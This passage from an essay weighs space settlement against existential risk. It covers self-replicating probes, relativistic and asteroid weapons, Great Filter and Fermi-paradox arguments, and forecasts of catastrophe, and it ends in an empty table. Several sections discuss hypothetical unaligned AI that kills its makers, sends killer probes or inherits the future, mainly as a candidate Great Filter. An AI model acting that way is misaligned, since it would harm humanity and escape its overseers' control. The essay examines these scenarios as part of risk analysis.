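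In 2017 Musk estimated that Mars could become self-sustaining 40 to 100 years after the first ship went there. If the first ship lands in 2031, that means between 2071 and 2131. Musk's dates have slipped before, so a prudent estimate allows for twice the time, which moves the later date to 2231. A reasonable range for the first independent settlement is therefore 2070 to 2230. It could come sooner if robots learn to build and repair nearly everything without human help, or never if Cowen is right that space offers people little economic reason to go.

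### From one planet to every galaxy

The trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years at the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres a second, and a little over 40 years at a tenth of the speed of light. Giving a 500-tonne ship the higher speed takes at least as much energy as humanity now uses in four months, and the ship must also slow down on arrival. A crew that had children on the way would need to be large enough to maintain genetic variety. Simulations have put the minimum at 98 people, while the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 in 2014.

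Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argued that a civilisation with large-scale industry in space could avoid most of these difficulties by sending machines. Its probes would carry replicators, machines that build copies of themselves from whatever they find. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a replicator would weigh 30 grams, since an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak.

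The energy would come from a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built with metal from Mercury. Automated mines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a tenth of the power would go to lifting, that half of the material could be used for collectors, and that turning it into collectors in orbit would take five years.

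On those figures, each square kilometre of collectors lifts enough metal in five years to make about 670 more. Six cycles would produce enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

Electromagnetic guns would then launch the probes directly to distant galaxies. Each probe would carry a rocket only for slowing down. The launch times below assume that the whole swarm powers the guns.

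| Rocket for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title are therefore the time the civilisation would need to launch the fusion probes. The probes would still take millions or billions of years to reach another galaxy, but the civilisation would have no more work to do.

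The result depends much more on self-replication and full automation than on these numbers. If each cycle on Mercury multiplied the collectors by only ten instead of 670, the work would take about 83 years, which is still quick. If the machines needed human repairs or parts from Earth, the growth would stall. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed AI and self-replicating machines would be available within the next few millennia. AI has come much sooner, but nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

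Armstrong and Sandberg considered dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe, so their plan sends 40 to each galaxy to make sure that one arrives. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, the same formula would require about 700 trillion probes for the farthest galaxies. If the fission rocket were half as efficient, its launch mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

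Neither change would do much to prevent travel to nearby stars, because the distances are shorter and probes can go more slowly. To slow down from a tenth of light speed, the fission rocket would need only about 12 kilograms at launch for every kilogram it delivered. But these probes would carry no people, so they would continue human civilisation only if the machines could raise humans on arrival or if people were willing to regard the machines as their descendants.

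### The power to expand is power to destroy

Anything that moves fast enough to reach the stars is also a weapon. The kinetic energy of a mass m at speed v is

E = (γ − 1) × m × c², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. At a tenth of light speed γ is 1.00504, so one tonne carries 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about 108 megatons. That is roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb anyone has tested. In principle the world's power stations generate that much energy in a day and a half.

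The engineer Kenneth Roy exaggerates when he writes on the website Centauri Dreams that a space shuttle at this speed would be a planet killer. A loaded shuttle weighed about 100 tonnes, so it would carry some 11,000 megatons of energy, while the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs released roughly 100 million megatons. The shuttle would also probably break up high in the atmosphere, though it could still do as much damage as a large nuclear war.

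Armstrong and Sandberg's launcher would be far more dangerous. Each of its fission probes would carry about 116,000 megatons of kinetic energy, and the launcher would fire around 130,000 a second. In less than a hundredth of a second, it could send as much energy as the dinosaur-killing asteroid had towards any planet its operators chose.

The targets might have time to react if they were far enough away. Light from the launch travels faster than the projectile, so the warning time is d/v − d/c, where d is the distance, v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light. From ten light years away, a projectile at half the speed of light gives ten years' warning, and one at 99% gives 37 days. From Mars at its average distance from Earth, a projectile at a tenth of the speed of light gives less than two hours.

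Asteroids could be weapons much sooner, because they already have the energy and need only a small push. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect a harmless one towards it. Changing an asteroid's speed along its orbit by one centimetre a second shifts its position by about 9,500 kilometres after ten years, more than the radius of the Earth.

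The dilemma arises because large impacts are rare. The natural chance that an asteroid causes human extinction is usually put at about one in 100 million a year, according to *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a paper by the astronomer Milan Ćirković. If the chance of misusing a deflection system were greater than that, the system would add more risk of extinction than it removed. Sotos's example of a one in ten million chance that a capable person ends civilisation in a given year is ten times higher.

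Current technology is too weak to raise the problem. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and changed its speed by less than three millimetres a second. An asteroid ten kilometres wide is roughly 250,000 times heavier. A diverted asteroid would also take years to arrive, and its intended victims could divert it again if they had a spacecraft ready. But mining and moving asteroids on a large scale would make aiming them much easier.

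The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a wider case against expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020). According to Roy's review, Deudney argues that settling space would make human survival less likely. Whoever controlled Earth orbit could strike anywhere within minutes and so dominate every other country. Habitats would be so fragile that their rulers might need to watch everyone in them, as in Bostrom's panopticon. Distant settlements could develop into separate human species, with little reason to cooperate and many ways to bombard one another with rocks. Deudney would keep satellites and other activities that protect the Earth but prohibit colonies.

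Roy replies that people will develop AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology on Earth anyway because they are so useful, and that countries can deliver nuclear weapons without going through space. Both points are fair, but they do not apply to asteroids and fast ships, which become dangerous only because people expand. Roy acknowledges this when he asks how anyone would protect the Earth from one deranged person with control of an asteroid or a starship, and he leaves the problem to those who favour expansion.

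Torres argued in 2018 that settlers would diverge so much, and live so far apart, that no government could keep the peace between them. Ćirković replied that war between stars would hardly ever be worthwhile, because an invader would face long delays and much better supplied defenders, and could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. This is persuasive about conquest, but an attacker who wants only to destroy a rival needs no supply line. Ćirković also objects that Torres treats a colony on Mars like one in another galaxy. Signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so governments there could negotiate much as they do now, but the short distances would also let projectiles arrive quickly.

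### Which threats distance stops

Even if expansion created no new dangers, settlements would protect humanity only against disasters that stay in one place. Ord calls some risks correlated across planets, meaning that a disaster on one makes the same disaster more likely on others. He puts disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values in this group. He considers the risks from an AI with harmful goals and from vacuum collapse almost completely correlated. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would destroy everything in its path.

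A simple calculation shows how much correlation matters. Let p be the chance that a local disaster destroys any one settlement in a century, and c the chance of a disaster that destroys them all. With n independent settlements, the chance of losing everything is

c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If each planet has an independent 10% chance of destruction per century, and there is also a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys every planet at once, a civilisation on one planet has a 10.9% chance of being destroyed in a century. Settling a second planet reduces this to 2% and a third to 1.1%, but further settlements can't reduce it below 1%.

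| Threat | Does distance protect an independent settlement? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war on Earth, supervolcano, asteroid impact | Yes |
| Engineered disease | Mostly, if the journey is longer than the time before symptoms appear |
| Nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst | Only if the settlement is around another star or heavily shielded |
| Attack by missiles or fast projectiles | Partly, because it provides warning |
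| Software attack or a hostile AI | Not while the settlements communicate, and perhaps not afterwards |
| Tyranny or a destructive ideology | Not while the settlements communicate |
| Vacuum collapse | No |

The trip to Mars takes at least six months, which is long enough to reveal most infections on the way. The trip to the Moon takes three days, less than the usual incubation period of Covid, so a lunar city would need its own quarantine. An infection that stays hidden for years, as HIV does, could reach either place.

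Refuges on Earth could also survive the threats that distance stops most reliably. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would still have breathable air, water and normal gravity, so it would probably be easier to live on than Mars. Stocked shelters and self-sufficient islands could therefore provide much of the same protection sooner and for far less money. Space settlements are most useful against something that would seek out or infect everybody on Earth, such as a disease with no treatment, or against a catastrophe that made the whole planet uninhabitable.

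The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settlement would lower existential risk enough, or soon enough, to make a long future likely. He argues that humanity might not survive until independent settlements exist, and that they would not remove the most serious dangers anyway. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the EA Forum, accepts that many settlements would stay vulnerable but argues that a few surviving settlements would be enough for a long future. Some groups would go to space to get away from everyone else. A harmful AI or ideology that travels as information can spread only if somebody receives it, and these groups could refuse to.

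Readers of the essay were not convinced by its argument about AI. One objected that a hostile AI could send killer probes instead of messages, and that a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Anything able to kill everybody on Earth could probably also destroy a handful of fragile habitats that need advanced technology to keep people breathing. The essay's defence is that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down a few isolated people on Pluto. That is plausible for an AI that only wanted to stop humans interfering with it, but less so for one that wanted all the available matter and energy.

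The essay also compares planets to Europe and the Americas, which oceans once kept from fighting each other. But the oceans protected people in the Americas only until Europeans could cross them, and then war and unfamiliar diseases killed a large part of the population. Distance protects a settlement only while nobody has much better ships, so an isolated settlement would also have to keep up technologically.

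Lasers are probably a smaller problem than the essay suggests. Deudney warned that huge ones could strike across the inner solar system almost as quickly as missiles cross the Earth. But a reader cited an estimate that, against a target able to react, they would work only up to about one light second, which is less than the distance from the Earth to the Moon.

Another reader raised a more serious objection, that every new colony is another place where somebody could invent a weapon that destroys all the colonies. In the formula, c would grow with the number of settlements. If each one had a 1% chance per century of producing such a weapon, ten would have a combined chance of 9.6%, nearly as high as the 10.9% that a single planet faced at the start. Settlements would then protect people only if such weapons were impossible, if someone could police every colony, or if the colonies were too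 far apart for one weapon to reach them all.

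## What the silence of the sky shows

The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old, and even slow ships could cross it in a small fraction of that time. If many civilisations had arisen and some had survived to expand, humans would probably have noticed. Astronomers have found no signals, artificial structures or visitors. Self-destruction could explain this silence, but the silence is evidence for it only if many civilisations arose and nothing else is likely to have stopped them.

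### An early filter or a late one

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) divides the path from dead matter to a civilisation that fills space into nine stages: a suitable star system, self-copying molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, the stage humanity has reached, and rapid expansion. Nobody within sight seems to have completed this path, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. If the hard step is in humanity's past, hardly anyone gets this far. If it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation that reaches the human stage fails afterwards.

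Evidence that life evolves easily is therefore bad news about the future, so Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that spacecraft would find Mars lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have begun millions of times across the galaxy, so its origin could not be the hard step. A vertebrate fossil would be much worse news than bacteria, because it would mean that the steps from the origin of life to vertebrates were not the hard one either.

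Bostrom saw no reason to expect humanity to succeed where almost every other civilisation had failed. The EA Forum's *Great Filter* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks even a warning would be little help, because other civilisations would have noticed the danger too. Any precaution humans think of has probably occurred to many civilisations that died out anyway.

Life could have started quickly on Earth even if it almost never starts elsewhere. It appeared within several hundred million years of the planet's formation, from which Sagan concluded that "as soon as conditions permit, up it pops". Hanson explained why this doesn't follow. Suppose a thief has one hour to open five locks by trying combinations, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The thief nearly always fails. In the rare successes, the three hardest locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours,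 so their times barely reflect how hard they are. Earth is like one of the successful thefts, since otherwise nobody would be here to study it.

Bostrom looked for evolutionary steps that took a long time and happened only once. Complex cells are a good candidate, because they evolved about 1.8 billion years after simple ones and, as far as biologists know, only once.

### How reliable self-destruction would have to be

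The filter has to be strong enough to explain silence among about 10²² stars. Hanson suggested nine hard biological steps, plus having a suitable star and surviving the present period. If one candidate in 100 passes each of these eleven steps, one in 10²² passes them all. In this example, 99% of civilisations destroy themselves or permanently ban colonisation, which accounts for only one of the eleven factors of 100. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million escapes disaster at the human stage. Even then, the other steps would have to stop all but one candidate in 10¹⁶.

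The requirement is weaker for the Milky Way alone, but still severe. If n civilisations have arisen and each has a chance s of surviving to expand, the chance that none has expanded is (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Civilisations that have arisen | Expected survivors if 99% destroy themselves | Share that must destroy themselves for an even chance of no survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 93.3% |
| 100 | 1 | 99.3% |
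| 10,000 | 100 | 99.993% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.99993% |

In the last row, the total hazard before a civilisation could expand would have to reach about 14, or 7% a year if settlement takes two centuries. Most estimates of the annual chance of nuclear war are below 1%, and few nuclear wars would permanently prevent expansion.

The hazard would also have to be this high for very different kinds of creature. Suppose one civilisation in 10,000 consists of beings as cooperative as worker ants, who would never use weapons on each other. A million civilisations would include about 100 of these, and any one of them could fill the galaxy. Hanson had a similar complaint about Sagan and his colleague William Newman, who expected civilisations either to destroy themselves or to lose their aggression and with it their interest in galactic empires. Some might, but neither writer explained why nearly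 all would.

Collapses that end in recovery hardly matter on this scale. Bostrom pointed out that a species on a much older planet could have failed a thousand times and still have reached the Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are also poor explanations for the silence, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) describes gamma-ray bursts, violent explosions in distant space, as possibly the closest known thing to a Great Filter, but questions whether even they are lethal enough.

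Bostrom's best candidate for what destroys civilisations before they spread is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys it. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a weapon as simple as the bomb he imagines, made from glass and a battery, would threaten a civilisation of ants as well as one of humans. A civilisation that settled other worlds before discovering it might still survive.

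### Whether an empty galaxy is surprising

All these calculations start from the number of civilisations that have arisen, which nobody knows. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argued that people expect a crowded galaxy because they multiply single best guesses without accounting for how uncertain each one is.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an example with nine made-up factors that multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small at once.

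Sandberg and colleagues then gave every term in the Drake equation a range. For L, the average lifetime of a civilisation, they used 100 years to ten billion, with each order of magnitude equally likely. The most uncertain term by far was the share of suitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how chemistry produced the first living things, so the team let the rate at which life begins vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

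"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimated a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy but a median of 0.32. Before accounting for searches of the sky, it put the chance that humanity is alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. It then updated these estimates to reflect astronomers' failure to find signs of other civilisations.

| Evidence added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median L (years) |
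|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1,000,000 |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 |
| No galaxy whose inhabitants use most of its starlight | 66% | 54% | 900,000 |
| No settlers in our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 1,000,000 |

The absence of alien settlers makes it almost certain that humanity is alone in the galaxy, but it barely changes the median estimate of how long a civilisation lasts. It mainly lowers the median estimate of the share of planets on which life begins, from 0.64 to about 3 in 10³⁸, because that share was extremely uncertain to begin with. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

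Their result depends heavily on that one factor. If biologists learned that life begins on at least one suitable planet in 100, the expected number of civilisations would be at least one per ten million galaxies, even with every other factor at the lowest value that Sandberg and colleagues allow. That is a thousand times too many to meet their test for humanity being alone in the observable universe. L would then have the widest range of any factor, and an empty sky would be much stronger evidence that civilisations are short-lived. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding life that began independently on Mars would greatly reduce that uncertainty, so Bostrom's hope that Mars is lifeless still makes sense.

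### Reasoning from our own existence

Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) gives a reason to expect a late filter that doesn't require any discovery on Mars. It starts from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which a theory becomes more likely in proportion to the number of people it contains who could be you.

One theory about a million planets might be that life is so difficult that only one planet reaches the human stage, and its inhabitants go on to expand. Another might be that all million reach the human stage and all but one civilisation dies. Both theories predict a single expanding civilisation, so the silence fits them equally well. But the second contains a million times as many civilisations like ours, so the self-indication assumption (SIA) makes it a million times as likely. This contradicts Sandberg and colleagues, because SIA counts most heavily against worlds where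 life almost never begins.

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compared the self-indication assumption (SIA) with two rival principles. At most one of the three can be right. SIA and one rival always imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction. Under the other rival, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were a random member of some group, such as all humans who will ever live. This assumption can also imply a larger future filter, depending on the group. Hanson accepted in *Very Bad News* that, given a Great Filter, "self-indication implies doom".

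Bostrom had objected to SIA itself some years earlier. If two theories of physics fit the data equally well and one implies a trillion times as many people, SIA makes that one almost certain before anyone does an experiment to tell them apart, which few physicists would accept.

Another objection accepts SIA but takes computer simulations into account. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that a civilisation that expanded could simulate far more people in our position than a million real planets could hold. SIA would then favour worlds in which some civilisation survived and expanded, and most people like us would be simulations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also finds that SIA stops implying doom once the calculation includes simulations. The objection works only if simulated people would have experiences like ours and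 somebody would choose to create them.

Rejecting SIA also has a drawback. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects it must accept the doomsday argument, which says that humanity will probably end fairly soon because people alive now would otherwise be unusually early in its history. Philosophers disagree about which principle to use, and the choice changes the odds in Grace's example by a factor of a million, so her argument is a weak basis for a forecast.

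### Civilisations that expand too fast to see

In 2021 Hanson and several colleagues published a model in which some civilisations survive and the sky still looks empty. They called the survivors "grabby" because they spread at close to the speed of light and transform whatever they reach. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, light from such an expansion arrives only slightly ahead of the expansion itself, so most civilisations that can still look at the sky will not have seen one yet.

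How much warning we would get of an expanding civilisation depends on its speed. If it began spreading towards us from a billion light years away at 99% of light speed, its light would reach us about ten million years before it did, ignoring the expansion of the universe. At half light speed the gap would be a billion years, and astronomers would have plenty of time to notice.

Hanson offers the model partly to explain why humans exist so early. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, yet humanity appeared when the universe was less than 14 billion years old. If grabby civilisations eventually take all the available space, a species like ours can arise only before they do. Aaronson identified the main gap in this explanation. Trillions of times more experiences may eventually occur inside the expanding regions than outside them, so it is odd that we are outside. Hanson takes it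 as given that our experience is of the human kind.

The model also explains distant silence better than nearby silence. One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that the Milky Way is only about 100,000 light years across, so a civilisation that needed ten million years to master space travel would still have had plenty of time to fill it. In Hanson's model the galaxy is empty because the hard steps of evolution make civilisations extremely rare, though some may also destroy themselves.

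### Two estimates from 2026

Two recent papers use the absence of contact to study how long civilisations last or take to emerge. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, derived the 5,000-year upper limit on L from a shortened Drake equation:

N = n × f × L / 5 billion

Here n is the number of Earth-like habitable planets in the galaxy, f is the share that ever produce a technological civilisation, and five billion years is roughly how long such a planet supports life. If n is a million and f is 1, N is L divided by 5,000, so at most one civilisation exists at a time if L is 5,000 years or less.

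Their range for n is 100,000 to ten million planets, which would put the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in a thousand produced a technological civilisation, the limit would be five million years. They set f at 1, arguing that life appeared early on Earth and that evolution tends towards complexity. Hanson's locks show that life's early appearance proves little. Even with f at 1, civilisations that lasted up to about 100,000 years could overlap without detecting one another.

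In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) asked how likely it is that a signal would have reached the Earth during the 65 years that people have been able to detect one. In their model, planets pass through four stages, from no life to a "Space Age", and can fall back. They counted only civilisations within 500 light years, a region that holds about two million of the galaxy's at least 100 billion stars.

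They tried 100,000 random combinations of settings for each assumed share of stars with a habitable planet. The median chance of contact was at most 7% if a tenth of stars had one, and at most 42% if 60% did. When they kept only the combinations in which civilisations take about 4.5 billion years to emerge, as on Earth, these figures fell to 0.9% and 5.4%. The chance was below 5% only in combinations where the average emergence time was at least about a billion years. Some of the combinations below 5% had a Space Age of 10,000 years, so short lifetimes are not needed to explain the lack of signals.

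However, Spahn and Teufl cap the average Space Age at 10,000 years and assume that civilisations never leave home. Their model shows that hearing nothing from short-lived neighbours is unsurprising, but it doesn't address the harder question of why no civilisation has lasted millions of years and spread.

### AI as the filter

Mark Bailey suggested in 2023, in a paper for intelligence analysts, that AI might be the Great Filter. The astronomer Michael Garrett developed the idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), proposing that civilisations develop superhuman AI before they can establish themselves on several planets, and typically last less than 200 years as a result. Competition makes the danger worse, because a government that adopts AI early gains an advantage over rivals that stop to build safeguards. If L is 200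 years, Sagan's figures give about 20 civilisations in the galaxy at any time, roughly 20,000 light years apart, and they would probably never notice one another.

Timing is the strong part of this proposal. Humans have developed capable AI well before establishing any independent settlement in space. If other species also found computers easier to build than self-sufficient cities, most of them would develop AI before they could settle elsewhere.

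But an AI that killed its makers and kept their industry running would itself be a technological civilisation. It would need no air or food, could wait through long journeys, and might want more matter and energy. Replacing one expanding civilisation with another does not explain an empty sky. A reader of Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* concluded that people who accept her argument should worry less about AI relative to other dangers.

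AI could still be a filter if it usually destroyed its makers without outlasting them, for example by helping them make diseases or fight faster and deadlier wars. An AI might also survive and not try to expand, but nearly every AI that any species built would have to behave this way. So AI could be very likely to destroy humanity and still be a poor explanation of the silence.

### Expansion that is hard to see

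In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) thinks that AI would make expansion harder to avoid. The paper responds to a 2026 article by Sergey Popov, who argued that rational AI advisers might talk civilisations out of galactic expansion if the main motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees that AI might reject planting flags and founding human colonies, but sees no reason why it would refuse to make backups.

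The argument is that a civilisation should send backups to other stars if p × V is greater than c, where p is the chance that a disaster destroys everything it has in one place, V is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and c is the value of the resources the backups would use. Those resources could be very small. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces in half a day. It could cross the galaxy in about ten million years.

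Ivliev expects this expansion to be slow and inconspicuous. Small machines would lie dormant for long periods, use little power and make only a limited number of copies of themselves. They might carry genomes or embryos but no living passengers. Searches for whole galaxies of artificial structures would miss them, so Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for old probes.

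He still believes that no civilisation in our part of the galaxy reached this stage long ago, because he would expect at least a few of its machines to be here. He puts a large part of the filter just before the point at which industry in space can maintain and extend itself, and guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. His inference from the absence of machines is weak, because nobody has searched the Moon and the asteroids closely enough to find a dormant object the size of a suitcase.

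To explain why the sky looks natural, quiet expansion also has to be nearly universal. Hanson argued that civilisations and colonies that use more of the available resources will outnumber those that hold back. A survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none whose inhabitants were using more than 85% of the starlight. If civilisations commonly expand, every one within view must have held back for millions of years, which is as strong a claim about alien behaviour as universal self-destruction.

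## What existential-risk estimates say about the race

Our failure to detect other civilisations is weak evidence about the risk to humanity, but several researchers have estimated that risk directly. Their estimates for the rest of this century or the next hundred years range from about 1% to 50%, partly because the researchers disagree and partly because they count different events. We can use the survival formula to convert these estimates into yearly hazard rates and compare those with the time that settlement would take.

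### Ord's one in six

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six.

Ord could base his estimates for natural disasters on geologists' rough knowledge of how often large asteroids strike and volcanoes erupt. For nuclear war and climate change, he asked what it would take to kill everyone or prevent recovery. According to the review on the blog Slate Star Codex, he expected survivors in places like New Zealand and put the risk from nuclear war and from climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

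Ord had no such record for unaligned AI, AI whose goals conflict with those of humans, so he reasoned from expert opinion. Experts seemed to think there was roughly an even chance that AI agents would outperform humans at almost every task within the century. Ord thought nobody should be shocked if such agents then inherited the future, and he put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10. That implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe once the agents exist. If they are almost certain to arrive this century, which looks much more likely in 2026 than it did in 2020, the same reasoning gives 1 in 5 overall, unless people have also become better at controlling AI.

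*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are neither completely objective nor precise, and are meant only to show "the right order of magnitude". Taken literally, that allows for a risk anywhere from about 2% to near certainty.

In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thought that the risk from climate change had fallen since *The Precipice* and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. Neither change affects his total risk estimate much, because the two causes together account for only about 0.2 percentage points of it.

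### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular dangers. Participants made forecasts, debated them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, and they could never reward a correct forecast of extinction. For the distant questions, they therefore rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive explanations.

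The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

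Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. The format may have been partly responsible. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the original reasoning by the time they came.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups searched together for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but still did not move much closer. Their estimates for the next thousand years were far more similar. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that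 time, such as through a major fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the results did not settle whether the experts or the superforecasters were right. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. In these cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters, so their forecasts were closer on AI but further off on cheap hydrogen and carbon capture.

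The institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on extinction. The surprise about AI is a reason to raise the superforecasters' figure, because they said in a later survey that their estimate would rise if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrived by 2070. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that respondents raised their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% in that case. An increase of that size would still leave their total for extinction below 2%.

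### How small the natural risk is

Estimates of natural extinction risk rest on much better evidence. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred a limit from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If the chance of natural extinction were one in 87,000 a year, a species would have only a 10% chance of lasting that long. At one in 14,000 a year, its chance of surviving would be less than one in a million. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000.

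Like the record of safe inventions, this record comes from survivors and might be misleading. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues tested this by supposing that a species must take some step, such as acquiring language, before it can study its past. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that took the step in time would nearly all have taken it early, much as Hanson's successful thieves opened even the hard locks quickly. Those species would have short histories, unlike humans. When the step happens by chance at a constant rate, allowing for this bias raises the upper limits on extinction risk by less than a factor of two.

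The argument fails if the step always takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because every species able to study its past would then have a long past. The researchers find this implausible, since luck plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change.

A rate of one in 870,000 a year is about one in 8,700 a century, so Ord's one in six is more than a thousand times as high. Natural disasters, Dick's reason for wanting a settlement in space, are therefore a minor part of the race. The limit covers only extinction, though, and a volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might still bring down a civilisation that depends on power grids and imported food.

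### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026, which used the same threshold of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gave it a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the chance was 10%, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The median expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI in the slow scenario and two thirds in the rapid one.

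A larger survey in 2023 asked AI researchers about the chance that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The question had no deadline, so the answers can't be converted to a yearly rate. A version that asked about the next hundred years also had a median of 5%, or about 0.05% a year from AI alone.

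Some recent figures sound much worse because they count much smaller events. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of harm from AI. They judged 18 of these at least 10% likely to have a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took extra precautions, with the highest figure, 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and Covid exceeded both thresholds many times over. Mistaking 21.5% for the five-year risk to civilisation would give a hazard of 4.8% a year and a less than 1% chance of surviving a century.

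### Which estimates concern cheap weapons

A high estimate of total existential risk supports premise 1 only if much of that risk comes from cheap, widely held weapons. The table compares Ord's estimates for each cause with the superforecasters' medians, which Hadshar lists. The tournament's organisers asked about engineered disease only in a later survey, because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

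| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: over a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
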